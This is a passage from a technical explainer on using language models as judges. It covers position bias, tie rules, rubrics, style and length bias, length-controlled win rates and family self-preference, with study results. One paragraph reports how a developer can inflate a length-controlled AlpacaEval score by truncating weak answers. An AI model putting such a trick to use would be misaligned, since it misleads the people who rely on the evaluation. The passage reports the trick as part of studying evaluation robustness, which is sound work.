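The third step is worth testing separately. If the code skips it, every consistent preference becomes a tie, and a judge that always picks the first answer looks perfectly consistent.

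Chain of thought takes one call. The reasoning has to come before the verdict because a model writes its reply in order, and an explanation written afterward can't affect the verdict.

A scored rubric also takes one call. The judge scores both answers on each criterion, and then either the judge states a verdict or the code computes one from the scores. The rubric in Soumik's *Judging the Judges* has five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth), each scored from 1 to 5. The judge states the verdict separately, so it can choose the answer with the lower scores.

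The merged prompt asks for the criterion scores and the step-by-step reasoning in one reply. The team runs it in both orders and applies the same tie rule, so it takes two calls. Counting only the calls would underestimate its cost, because each reply is also longer.

### Results on MT-Bench

Soumik published the comparison in April 2026 and revised it in June. It covers nine strategies, including the bare prompt, and five judges from four providers. Every judge evaluated the same 400 MT-Bench pairs, which people had labelled as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label exactly, so a tie verdict was wrong if the person had chosen a winner. The table gives agreement with the human labels.

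| Judge | Bare prompt | Order swap | Rubric | Chain of thought | Merged prompt, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

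The merged prompt raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini Flash's by 7.5. Kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Claude and from 0.42 to 0.55 for Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini Pro did not gain significantly from any of the fixes, although a study of this size could miss a true gain of less than 4 or 5 points. GPT-4o's total stayed about the same because the merged prompt corrected 42 verdicts but spoiled 39 that the bare prompt had got right.

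Five of the improvements pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05. But the study makes 20 comparisons with the bare prompt, and one in 20 would pass by luck even if nothing worked, so Soumik applies a stricter threshold. The abstract reports that three improvements pass it, while a later passage reports two. The third is chain of thought for Claude, which has a p-value of 0.0009 in a regression and 0.004 in a simpler paired test. The corrected threshold for the third-smallest p-value is about 0.0028, so the choice of test probably explains the discrepancy. The merged prompt's gains for Claude and Flash pass with either test, but Llama's gain of 4.5 points doesn't pass with either.

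The merged prompt cost about 0.1 US cents per evaluation with Flash and 1.5 cents with Claude, or about $10 and $150 for 10,000 pairs. Llama was free through the Google service that Soumik used. Flash's 71.0% is the highest figure in the table, but its lead over Claude is only 1.5 points, and each figure has a margin of about 5 points either way. The results therefore support choosing Flash because it is cheaper and performs similarly to Claude, but they don't show that it is the better judge.

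Ties explain much of these results. People called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, so a judge that never declares a tie can't agree with them on more than 76% of pairs. Flash declared 17 ties with the bare prompt and 65 with the merged one. However, Gemini Pro's ties rose about as much, from 12 to 62, and its agreement did not improve. Extra ties raise agreement only when they fall on pairs that people also called ties.

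Claude, by contrast, declared 98 ties with the bare prompt, almost exactly as many as people did. Yet it had the lowest agreement of the five judges, so many of its ties must have been on the wrong pairs. Chain of thought cut its ties to 14. Soumik notes that Claude produced fewer ties with the merged prompt (50) than with a plain order swap (131), and suggests that a stronger prompt makes the two orders agree more often. Judging by the counts, a simpler explanation is that the bare prompt made Claude call ties too readily. For Flash, Gemini Pro and Llama, the merged prompt produced more ties than a plain order swap.

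There are other reasons for caution. The study has a single author, and its runs date from April to June 2025, so all five judges are now old. The bare prompt also asked for some reasoning, so the chain-of-thought column shows the effect of requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict, not of reasoning in general. The paper's decision procedure also recommends an order swap for Flash when the budget allows only one call, but a swap needs two.

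### Why order swap hurts when one answer is clearly better

Soumik tested the same fixes on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The shop's boots example is such a pair, with a correct one-line answer and a well-formatted wrong one.

| Judge | Bare prompt | Order swap | Rubric | Chain of thought | Merged prompt, both orders |
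|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

Swapping the order lowered agreement for every judge, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. (The paper's text gives the range as 3 to 13, which its table doesn't support.) The drops for GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Llama remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

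The tie rule makes this result almost unavoidable, as ten invented pairs from the refund shop show. In pairs 1 to 5, both bots give the right deadline, and people often find the answers equally good. In pairs 6 to 10, exactly one answer is wrong. "Before" means a single call with the current bot's answer shown first.

| Pair | Human verdict | Judge, current bot first | Judge, new bot first | After order swap | Effect |
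|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current | Current | Current | Current | Right before and after |
| 2 | New | New | New | New | Right before and after |
| 3 | Tie | Current | New | Tie | Wrong before, right after |
| 4 | Tie | Current | New | Tie | Wrong before, right after |
| 5 | Tie | New | New | New | Wrong before and after |
| 6 | Current | Current | Current | Current | Right before and after |
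| 7 | New | New | New | New | Right before and after |
| 8 | Current | Current | New | Tie | Right before, wrong after |
| 9 | New | Current | New | Tie | Wrong before and after |
| 10 | Current | New | New | New | Wrong before and after |

In pairs 3, 4, 8 and 9, the judge picks whichever answer comes first. The order swap raises agreement from two out of five to four on the first five pairs, but lowers it from three to two on the last five, because the judge had pair 8 right and the tie rule changed that verdict to a tie. The judge already had pair 9 wrong, so changing it to a tie doesn't improve agreement under exact matching. In pairs 5 and 10, the judge prefers the new bot in both orders, so the swap changes nothing.

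The same reasoning gives a general formula. Assume that the judge never declares a tie itself. Let f_tie be the share of all pairs on which the verdict flips and people see a tie, and f_clear the share on which it flips and people see a winner. Whenever a verdict flips on a pair with a clear winner, exactly one of the two orders was right, so a single call would get half of those pairs right on average. The order swap gets none of them right, but it gets all the flipped ties right:

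change in agreement = f_tie − ½ f_clear

For the ten pairs, this is 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1, which matches the overall rise from five correct verdicts to six. Order swap raises agreement only if people would rate more than a third of the flipped pairs as ties. LLMBar has no ties, so by this formula order swap can only lower agreement there. On MT-Bench, Soumik's tie counts imply that people rated very roughly 70% of Flash's flipped pairs as ties, and 40% of Gemini Pro's. This would explain why Flash gained nearly 5 points from order swap and Pro less than one.

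The loss matters less when the team only wants a win rate, because a win rate usually counts a tie as half a win for each side. In pairs 6 to 10, the current bot wins three times when its answer comes first and once when it comes second. The order swap gives it two wins, the average of both, so the advantage of coming first cancels out. A gate that needs the right verdict on each pair doesn't get this benefit. But order swap removes wrong verdicts as well as right ones (without it, pair 9 would have gone through as a win for the wrong bot), so the gate can treat a disagreement between the two orders as unresolved and send the pair to a person.

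The rubric also contributed to Llama's results. Used alone, in a single call with no order swap, it lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 8 points, and the merged prompt lowered it by 13. A rubric that gives marks for completeness, clarity and reasoning depth may reward the surface appeal of the worse answers, though the other four judges coped with it. Yet on MT-Bench, the merged prompt was Llama's best option. Commey reports similar reversals for prompts that run an application rather than a judge. Adding generic rules cut one model's score on a document-based task from 26 out of 30 to 9.

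### Which verdicts flip

Whether a tie is a fair reading of a flipped verdict depends on why it flipped. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that most flips happen on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a tie is about right. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking. It gives each text i a strength θ_i and sets the probability that text i beats text j at

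P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

If the two texts are equally strong, each should win half the time, so a flip is no more surprising than two coin tosses landing differently. If their strengths differ by 3, the stronger text should win about 95% of the time, so a flip is probably an error.

The test used texts whose differences people had already measured: 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 graded student essays. Six small LLM judges compared texts from each set in both orders. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest pairs (the bottom quarter of the range) and 96% of the pairs furthest apart (the top quarter). The other judges showed the same pattern.

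Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case, with consistent verdicts on the reading passages only 22% of the time. Whenever swapping the texts changed its verdict, it had picked whichever text came first. Yet the ranking built from its verdicts correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as for GPT-5.4-nano (0.69), which was consistent 78% of the time. The few pairs on which Gemma was consistent contained enough information to order the texts, although a team that uses such a judge has to run many comparisons that yield only ties.

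Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the pairs furthest apart correlated strongly with the accuracy of the final ranking (0.90). Overall consistency had a weaker correlation (0.56) that was not significant. A team choosing a judge should therefore look at flips on pairs with an obvious winner rather than at the overall flip rate. However, the study used school passages and essays, not chatbot answers.

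A pair can also be hard for the judge without being close in quality. Norman and colleagues measured flips for 16 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items in subjects such as maths and coding with labels for objective correctness. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%. Each JudgeBench pair has one correct answer, so a tie means that the judge failed to identify it. If every flip went from one answer to the other, the tie rule would lower agreement by about 8.5 points for a judge with the median JudgeBench flip rate.

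By contrast, two strong judges released in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped only about 0.6 times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, so they have less to lose from order swap on such questions. But GLM-5, also from 2026, flipped more than twice as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, so not all recent judges follow this pattern. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning where models had it, which may have raised some of these rates, and they did not compare any fixes.

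A quick test with identical answers won't detect position bias, because a judge can easily rate two identical texts as equal and still favor one position when the texts differ. Soumik gave judges pairs of identical answers and found almost no preference for either position, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But running GPT-4o in both orders on real MT-Bench pairs raised its ties from 14 to 83.

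The number of remaining ties also depends on the judge. In *Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do materials and battery research, two Gemini models compared systems on 50 problems in both orders. For one pair of systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 36 ties and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned 5, so Pro's result is based on 14 problems and Flash's on 45. Flash agreed more often with the benchmark's own score, but that score isn't a human judgment, so the agreement doesn't establish that Flash's extra verdicts were correct.

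### When asking for reasoning helps

Chain of thought has the best record of the one-call fixes in Soumik's tests. It did not lower agreement for any judge on either benchmark, and on LLMBar it raised Claude's from 74% to 87%. If the bare prompt also led Claude to declare ties on LLMBar, which has none, much of that gain may come from Claude picking a winner instead. In the experiments on prior scores, however, chain of thought made the effect of a leftover score worse.

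Newer judges often have built-in reasoning, and telling those judges to reason may add little. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both with built-in reasoning switched on. The standard prompt asked the judge to compare two answers, explain its reasoning and choose A, B or a tie. A structured prompt asked it first to identify criteria and quote exact evidence from both answers. The judges saw 1,500 pairs in both orders, 500 from each of three datasets. In every pair, people had preferred one answer.

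The structured prompt raised Claude's agreement with people by 0.7 points and lowered GPT-5's by 0.2. Both intervals include zero and exclude gains above 1.7 points. The prompt also lengthened Claude's replies by about 46%, from 1,279 tokens to 1,864. Both prompts asked for an explanation, so the comparison tests the effect of extra structure, not the effect of asking for reasoning. Singh adds that the layout of a reasoning model's reply doesn't show when the model reached its verdict. It may do so during its built-in reasoning and only then write out the criteria.

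Singh also tried splitting the work between calls, as a team might do to keep an auditable record. In one version, the first call recorded the evidence without choosing a winner, and the second used only those notes to give the verdict. In another version, two calls each assessed one answer separately, and a third compared the two assessments.

| Procedure | Calls | Claude's tokens per verdict | Agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement, GPT-5 |
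|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 1 | 1,279 | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Structured prompt | 1 | 1,864 | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Verdict from notes on both answers | 2 | 4,183 | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Verdict from two separate assessments | 3 | 6,825 | 67.3% | 69.2% |

The split procedures cost several times as much and did worse. Their verdicts also flipped more often when the answers swapped places. With notes on both answers, Claude's flip rate was 18.9%, against 10.9% with the standard prompt. This is probably because the notes leave out details that the final call then can't check, but the design also adds a call and separates the stages, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. A team that wants a written record can keep one, as long as the call that gives the verdict still sees the original answers.

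### When a rubric helps

A rubric is more useful for some kinds of output than for others. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied judges of research agents, which search for information over many steps and then write a report. They took real agent runs and used a language model to insert one error into each, such as an invented citation, a repeated search or a missing piece of evidence. Two annotators checked the altered versions. This produced 140 pairs with an error in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the final report.

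The judge scored the original and the damaged version separately and succeeded only if the original got the higher score. Even the best judges failed on about half of the pairs. When judges had a rubric and the whole run or report to read, the highest success rates were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. Equal scores counted as failures, so rates below 50% don't mean that the judges did worse than guessing. Qwen3-32B never scored the original higher on reasoning errors, which gave it a success rate of 0%, but some of those failures could have been ties.

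Showing the judge a smaller piece of text helped far more consistently than the rubric did. When GPT-5.4 scored a single reasoning step, with the steps before it as context, its success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. All four judges in this comparison improved, on both reasoning and reports. But the judge was given the altered step or passage to score. Someone checking a real run doesn't know where the error is, so they would have to pay for a call on every step and then decide how to combine the scores. Wang and colleagues also found that some faults, such as a report drifting off topic, are easier to see in the whole text.

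With these smaller pieces, the effect of the rubric depended on the kind of text and on the judge:

| Judge | Reasoning steps, no rubric | Reasoning steps, rubric | Report passages, no rubric | Report passages, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.4% | 55.7% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 55.4% | 23.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.3% | 21.4% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 34.0% |

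The rubric helped every judge on reports, especially the two stronger ones. On reasoning steps, it made no real difference to the stronger judges and hurt the weaker ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rubric's criteria match common faults in reports well, such as a missing source or an unclear passage, while scoring a long reasoning trace on several criteria at once overloads a weak judge. Adding chain of thought to the rubric also helped mainly the stronger judges, and mainly on reports.

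Part of the rubric's benefit on reports may come from averaging. The average of several criterion scores can take more values than a single overall score, so ties are less common. This can't be the whole explanation, because averaging brought no benefit on reasoning steps. Still, a team that scores answers from 1 to 5 should check how often two versions tie before concluding that the judge can't tell them apart.

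These results favour a rubric for the shop. A refund answer is a short finished text, and the rubric can use specific checks, like the one on dates, instead of general criteria such as "clarity". The team should be more careful with a small judge, given how the general rubric affected Llama on LLMBar.

### Whether the verdict follows from the rubric

A judge can fill in a rubric and then give a verdict that doesn't follow from it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how common this is on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Their judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict in the same reply. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts the overall verdict o from the five criterion scores f₁ to f₅:

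o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

The weights β show how much each criterion counts, and ε is the part of the verdict that the scores don't explain. A more flexible version with squares and products of the scores explained only a little more.

| Judge | Share of the variation in verdicts that the scores leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 52% |
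| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges don't apply their rubric. The figures probably overstate the problem. The judge was told to consider how much each criterion should count for the kind of question, so a faithful judge might weigh correctness heavily for a maths problem and style heavily for a poem. An equation that uses the same weights for every question would count some of this legitimate variation as unexplained. Even so, changing weights seem unlikely to account for 90%. All of these judges are old, and newer ones may follow their rubrics more closely.

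The scores for most pairs of criteria also had a rank correlation above 0.93, so the five scores together contained little more information than one. Some correlation is expected because good answers tend to be good in several ways, but a more complete answer is often less concise, so a judge that scores the two separately should sometimes rate an answer high on one and low on the other. Conciseness scores were less correlated with the rest, but they had little effect on the judges' overall verdicts.

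A team can check its own judge for this without human labels. It stores the criterion scores with each verdict and counts how often the judge picks an answer that it scored lower on every criterion, or on the one criterion that should decide the verdict. Alternatively, code can compute the verdict from the scores. The shop's script could fail any answer that fails the deadline check, whatever its other scores, and use the remaining criteria only to choose between answers that pass. The verdict then always follows the rubric, but it can still be wrong if the scores are wrong, for example because the judge misread the date.

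## Removing the effect of length and formatting

Headings and bullet points may influence a judge's other scores even when it checks the refund deadline correctly. The team can strip the formatting before judging, instruct the judge to ignore it, or adjust the win rate afterwards. Each remedy can also discard something customers value, so the team should first measure how strongly length and formatting affect its judge's scores.

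### Measuring the preference with matched pairs

The signed score b can measure style bias as well as length bias. For style bias, each pair has one answer in markdown (the markup used for headings, bold text and bullet points) and one that gives the same information in plain prose. The markdown answer is the target, so a positive b means the judge favours markdown.

The judge has to compare every pair in both orders, or a preference for the first answer will look like a preference for markdown. Suppose a judge picks markdown in 45 of 50 pairs when it comes first (b = +0.8), but in only 20 of the same 50 when it comes second (b = −0.2), with no ties. The average of the two b values, +0.3, estimates the style bias, and half their difference, 0.5, estimates the position bias.

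Soumik's *Judging the Judges* uses 50 style pairs, ten on each of five topics, all written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first version of the paper, the markdown answer always came first, and all five judges scored between 0.76 and 0.92. The revision also tests the reverse order and averages the scores from both orders. No judge scores above 0.76 in the revision, and GPT-4o scores 0.10, although other results also changed between the versions.

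| Judge | Style bias, all topics | Maths and reasoning | Creative writing | Chose markdown on 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | – | 57% |

Preferring markdown isn't necessarily a bias, since a clear layout can make an answer easier to use. The last column addresses this. For 30 of the pairs, Soumik and one volunteer chose the answer they would rather read and use, and neither declared any ties. They picked markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, about as often as two people choosing at random would. Four of the five judges picked markdown far more often than they did. Llama's 73% understates its preference,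 because it picked prose only 3% of the time and called the other pairs ties.

The study is tiny, and one of its two annotators designed it. Soumik excluded a third annotator, who had picked the first response 30 times in a row. The margin of error on the 57% is about 13 points either way. The results are enough to conclude that Claude and the two Gemini models favor markdown more than these readers did, but not to estimate how much a typical customer would differ.

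The preference also depends on the topic. It is weakest in creative writing and generally stronger on technical and factual questions, where lists and headings are more likely to help the reader. Refund answers most resemble the factual questions, where the judges' preference ranged from +0.40 to +1.00.

### A length test that measured position

Length is harder to isolate because a longer answer with the same content has to contain padding. For each of Soumik's 50 length pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded version, which averaged 64 and 178 words respectively. The first version of the paper reported that all five judges preferred the shorter answer, but the revision withdrew that finding for most of them.

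| Judge | Length bias, first version | Length bias, revision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 |

The first version's scoring was wrong because it computed b as the preference for the first answer, the expansion, which was supposed to be longer than the original. In 16 of the 50 pairs, it was shorter. Under this scoring, a judge that always chose the longer answer would get only (34 − 16)/50 = +0.36, and one that always chose the shorter would get −0.36. Claude's −0.76 was therefore impossible for a judge that chose only by length, and could have revealed the error.

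The revision counts the tokens in each answer and checks whether the judge chose the one that was actually longer. By this measure, Gemini Pro and Llama favour longer answers. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to about ±0.28, so Flash's score is borderline and neither Claude's nor GPT-4o's is distinguishable from zero. Some judges' scores are positive and others negative, but there is no firm evidence that any judge prefers short answers. The revised paper still lists a preference for short answers among its main claims, although its own table contradicts it.

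Even the corrected scores may be misleading. If the verdicts stayed roughly the same between versions, comparing the two columns shows which pairs produced each score. Half the difference between Gemini Pro's two scores is 0.32, or 16 pairs out of 50, which means that it chose the longer answer in all 16 reversed pairs. In the other 34, where the expansion had worked, it chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one. The same calculation shows that Claude and Llama also chose the longer answer in all 16 reversed pairs, and suggests that Claude preferred the *shorter* answer in most of the other 34.

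In those 16 pairs, a model that was asked to lengthen an answer shortened it instead and may have dropped something useful. Soumik included them in the score. Reporting them separately would give a cleaner test of padding.

A bias test therefore needs its own test, which the team can easily run by scoring a few fake judges before any real one. A script that always picks the longer answer should get +1 on the length pairs. Scripts that always pick the first answer or always declare a tie should get 0, as long as every pair runs in both orders. The first version's scoring would have failed this check.

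### Stripping the formatting before judging

A script can delete formatting without changing the words. For the refund answers, the steps would be:

1. Copy both answers, leaving the versions that customers see unchanged.
2. Remove the markup for headings, bold text and bullets from both copies, and put each list item on its own line.
3. Check that the words, numbers and links still match the originals.
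4. Have the judge compare the plain copies.
5. Put the matched style pairs through the same steps and confirm that b is now close to zero.

Standardising the formatting with a script is safer than having a second model rewrite both answers in one style, because a rewrite can change their quality or correct a wrong date. Soumik recommends either normalising the formatting or telling the judge to disregard it, based on the size of the bias, but the nine strategies tested in the study include neither.

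Stripping formatting removes useful information when the layout is part of the task. A customer who asks for a table of return deadlines should get a table, and Python code without its indentation no longer works. Stripping can also introduce a new bias, because a bulleted list without its bullets becomes a series of fragments, which reads worse than an answer originally written as prose. The judge may then penalise the new bot for damage the script caused. A team that cares about layout can score it separately on the original answers and use the plain copies only to compare content.

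Length has no equivalent treatment, since cutting a long answer also removes content. The new bot's warm tone survives the script as well.

### Telling the judge to ignore it

An instruction such as "do not reward headings, lists or length" takes one line and keeps code and tables intact. But the judge still receives the formatting. The similar warning about leftover scores also helped on one task but not on another. The team should test the instruction with the same four-way comparison, this time with and without the formatting.

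Prompts that never mention formatting provide some indirect evidence. In the first version of *Judging the Judges*, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered style bias by 0.14 on average across four judges. The merged prompt, which adds a rubric and is run with the answers in both orders, lowered the average from 0.84 to 0.58. These figures predate the correction for position, and even if they are accurate, most of the bias remains.

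The same prompts also affected length bias. In the revised results, the merged prompt raised GPT-4o's length-bias score from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. Scores also rose for Llama and Gemini Flash, but Gemini Pro's fell from +0.40 to +0.32. A rubric that rewards completeness could plausibly cause such increases. A team that changes its prompt to fix one preference should measure the other again.

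Telling a judge not to reward length can also make it penalize useful detail. For example, it may mark down an answer for including the return address the customer needs. To detect this, the test set should include pairs in which the longer answer is better.

### Adjusting the win rate afterwards

Statistical control uses the judge's verdicts to estimate how much length affects them, then calculates what the win rate would be without that effect. It doesn't require changing the answers or the prompt.

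*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for answer length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

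Their regression predicts whether model m beats baseline b on instruction x:

P(m beats b) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term is the difference in quality between the models. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length influences the verdicts for this model. The tanh function levels off, so once the length difference is large, increasing it further has little effect. The last term allows for the difficulty γ_x of each instruction, because a model may be better at some tasks than others.

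The researchers first estimate the instruction difficulties from all models together, then fit the other terms for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions:

controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

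Suppose the shop's new bot has a quality advantage of 0.1 over the current one, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.6. If we leave out the instruction term, the raw win rate is logistic(0.1 + 0.6 × 0.76), or about 64%. Removing the length term lowers it to logistic(0.1), or about 52%, so most of the apparent lead came from length.

On AlpacaEval, the correction narrowed the range of the baseline model's win rate from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved the model up 20 places. That model's answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with 38 models in common, the p-value for that improvement is 0.07. The closer match suggests that the uncorrected judge favored long answers more than the Arena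 voters did. The voters may favor them too, though, so it doesn't prove that the length effect has gone.

The correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut every weak answer to a few characters and leave the good ones at normal length. The regression then attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would win far more often with longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the controlled rate was 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A simpler method averages the model's win rate on pairs where its answer was longer with its win rate on pairs where its answer was shorter. This method did much worse against the same trick, with a gain of 40.8 points.

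An honest team is more likely to have the problem that its models' answers don't overlap in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If the shop's new bot always writes three paragraphs and the current one always writes a sentence, no pair compares them at equal length, so the controlled win rate is a guess based on the shape of the formula. The paper suggests prompting the models for shorter or longer answers until the lengths overlap.

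### Style control on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which LMSYS (2024) posted that August, extend the Bradley–Terry model with four style features:

P(i beats j) = logistic[ θ_i − θ_j + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ ]

The features z are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the weights w show how much each difference affects the vote. The length difference is measured as a proportion of the combined length, (length_i − length_j)/(length_i + length_j), so the gap between 500 and 520 tokens counts as 0.02, and the gap between 20 and 40 as 0.33.

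Length had by far the largest effect. When the regression controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Li and colleagues warn that their data are observational. If a model gets more answers right because it writes out its reasoning, the regression may attribute part of that improvement to length.

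Style control has since become routine. Arena, as the site is now called, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji and emotional tone to the features, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and markdown. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added terms in May 2026 for two biases in a new source of votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns of the conversation.

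The weights don't carry over from one kind of task to another. In August 2025, Arena made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. A team should therefore fit the weights on its own judge and questions. Weights from human votes would correct for style's effect on the voters, which may differ from its effect on the judge.

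### When the longer answer is better

The main objection to all three remedies is that length and structure are sometimes part of quality. An answer that explains how to return the boots is longer than one that only gives the deadline, and many customers would find it more useful. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models at equal length, but the answers customers receive vary in length.

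Soumik tested whether judges prefer a full answer to a truncated one. Each of the 25 pairs contains a full answer, averaging 485 words, and the same answer cut at the end of a sentence to about 40% of its length. With the bare prompt, the five judges chose the full answer in 88% to 100% of pairs.

A judge that always picks the longer answer would also score 100% here, so this result can only be interpreted alongside the padded pairs. In both sets, the long answer is nearly three times as long as the short one. Yet Gemini Pro scored +0.40 on the padded pairs and chose the longer answer every time on the truncation pairs, so it was responding to more than length. The full answer also always came first, but the merged prompt, which runs both orders, still gave 88% to 100%, so position can't explain much of the result.

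These pairs also show how statistical control can go wrong. If one bot's answers are longer because they are more complete, the regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of quality, and may remove a lead the bot earned by giving better answers. The risk is smaller when length varies for reasons unrelated to content, for example when both bots answer some questions under a "be brief" instruction and others without one.

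The rubric can reduce the effect of length before any correction. If it lists what a refund answer needs, such as the right deadline and how to make a return if one is still possible, extra length earns marks only when it adds a missing item. The shop can then calculate the win rate with and without the correction, as Arena does. A lead that remains after the correction probably doesn't come from length or layout. If the lead disappears, someone should read a sample of the longer answers to see whether the extra text is useful to customers.

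## Choosing and combining judges

A judge can also favour a bot because of the model behind it. Suppose the shop's new bot runs on a model from the same family as the judge, while the current bot runs on another developer's model. If the new bot wins 60% of the comparisons, the team can't tell how much of the lead comes from the judge favouring its own family. The team could replace the judge or combine several, but a new judge may apply different standards, and judges often make the same mistakes as each other.

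### Measuring self-preference

Comparing the points a judge gives its own family's answers with the points it gives other answers mixes bias with real differences in quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two using four older open-weight model families. For 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from all four families in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. No model judged its own answers, so the test measures preference for the family rather than for the judge's own text. A win earned one point, and a tie or a verdict that flipped with the order earned half a point.

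| Family | Points from its own family's judge | Average points from the other three judges | Raw preference | Corrected preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

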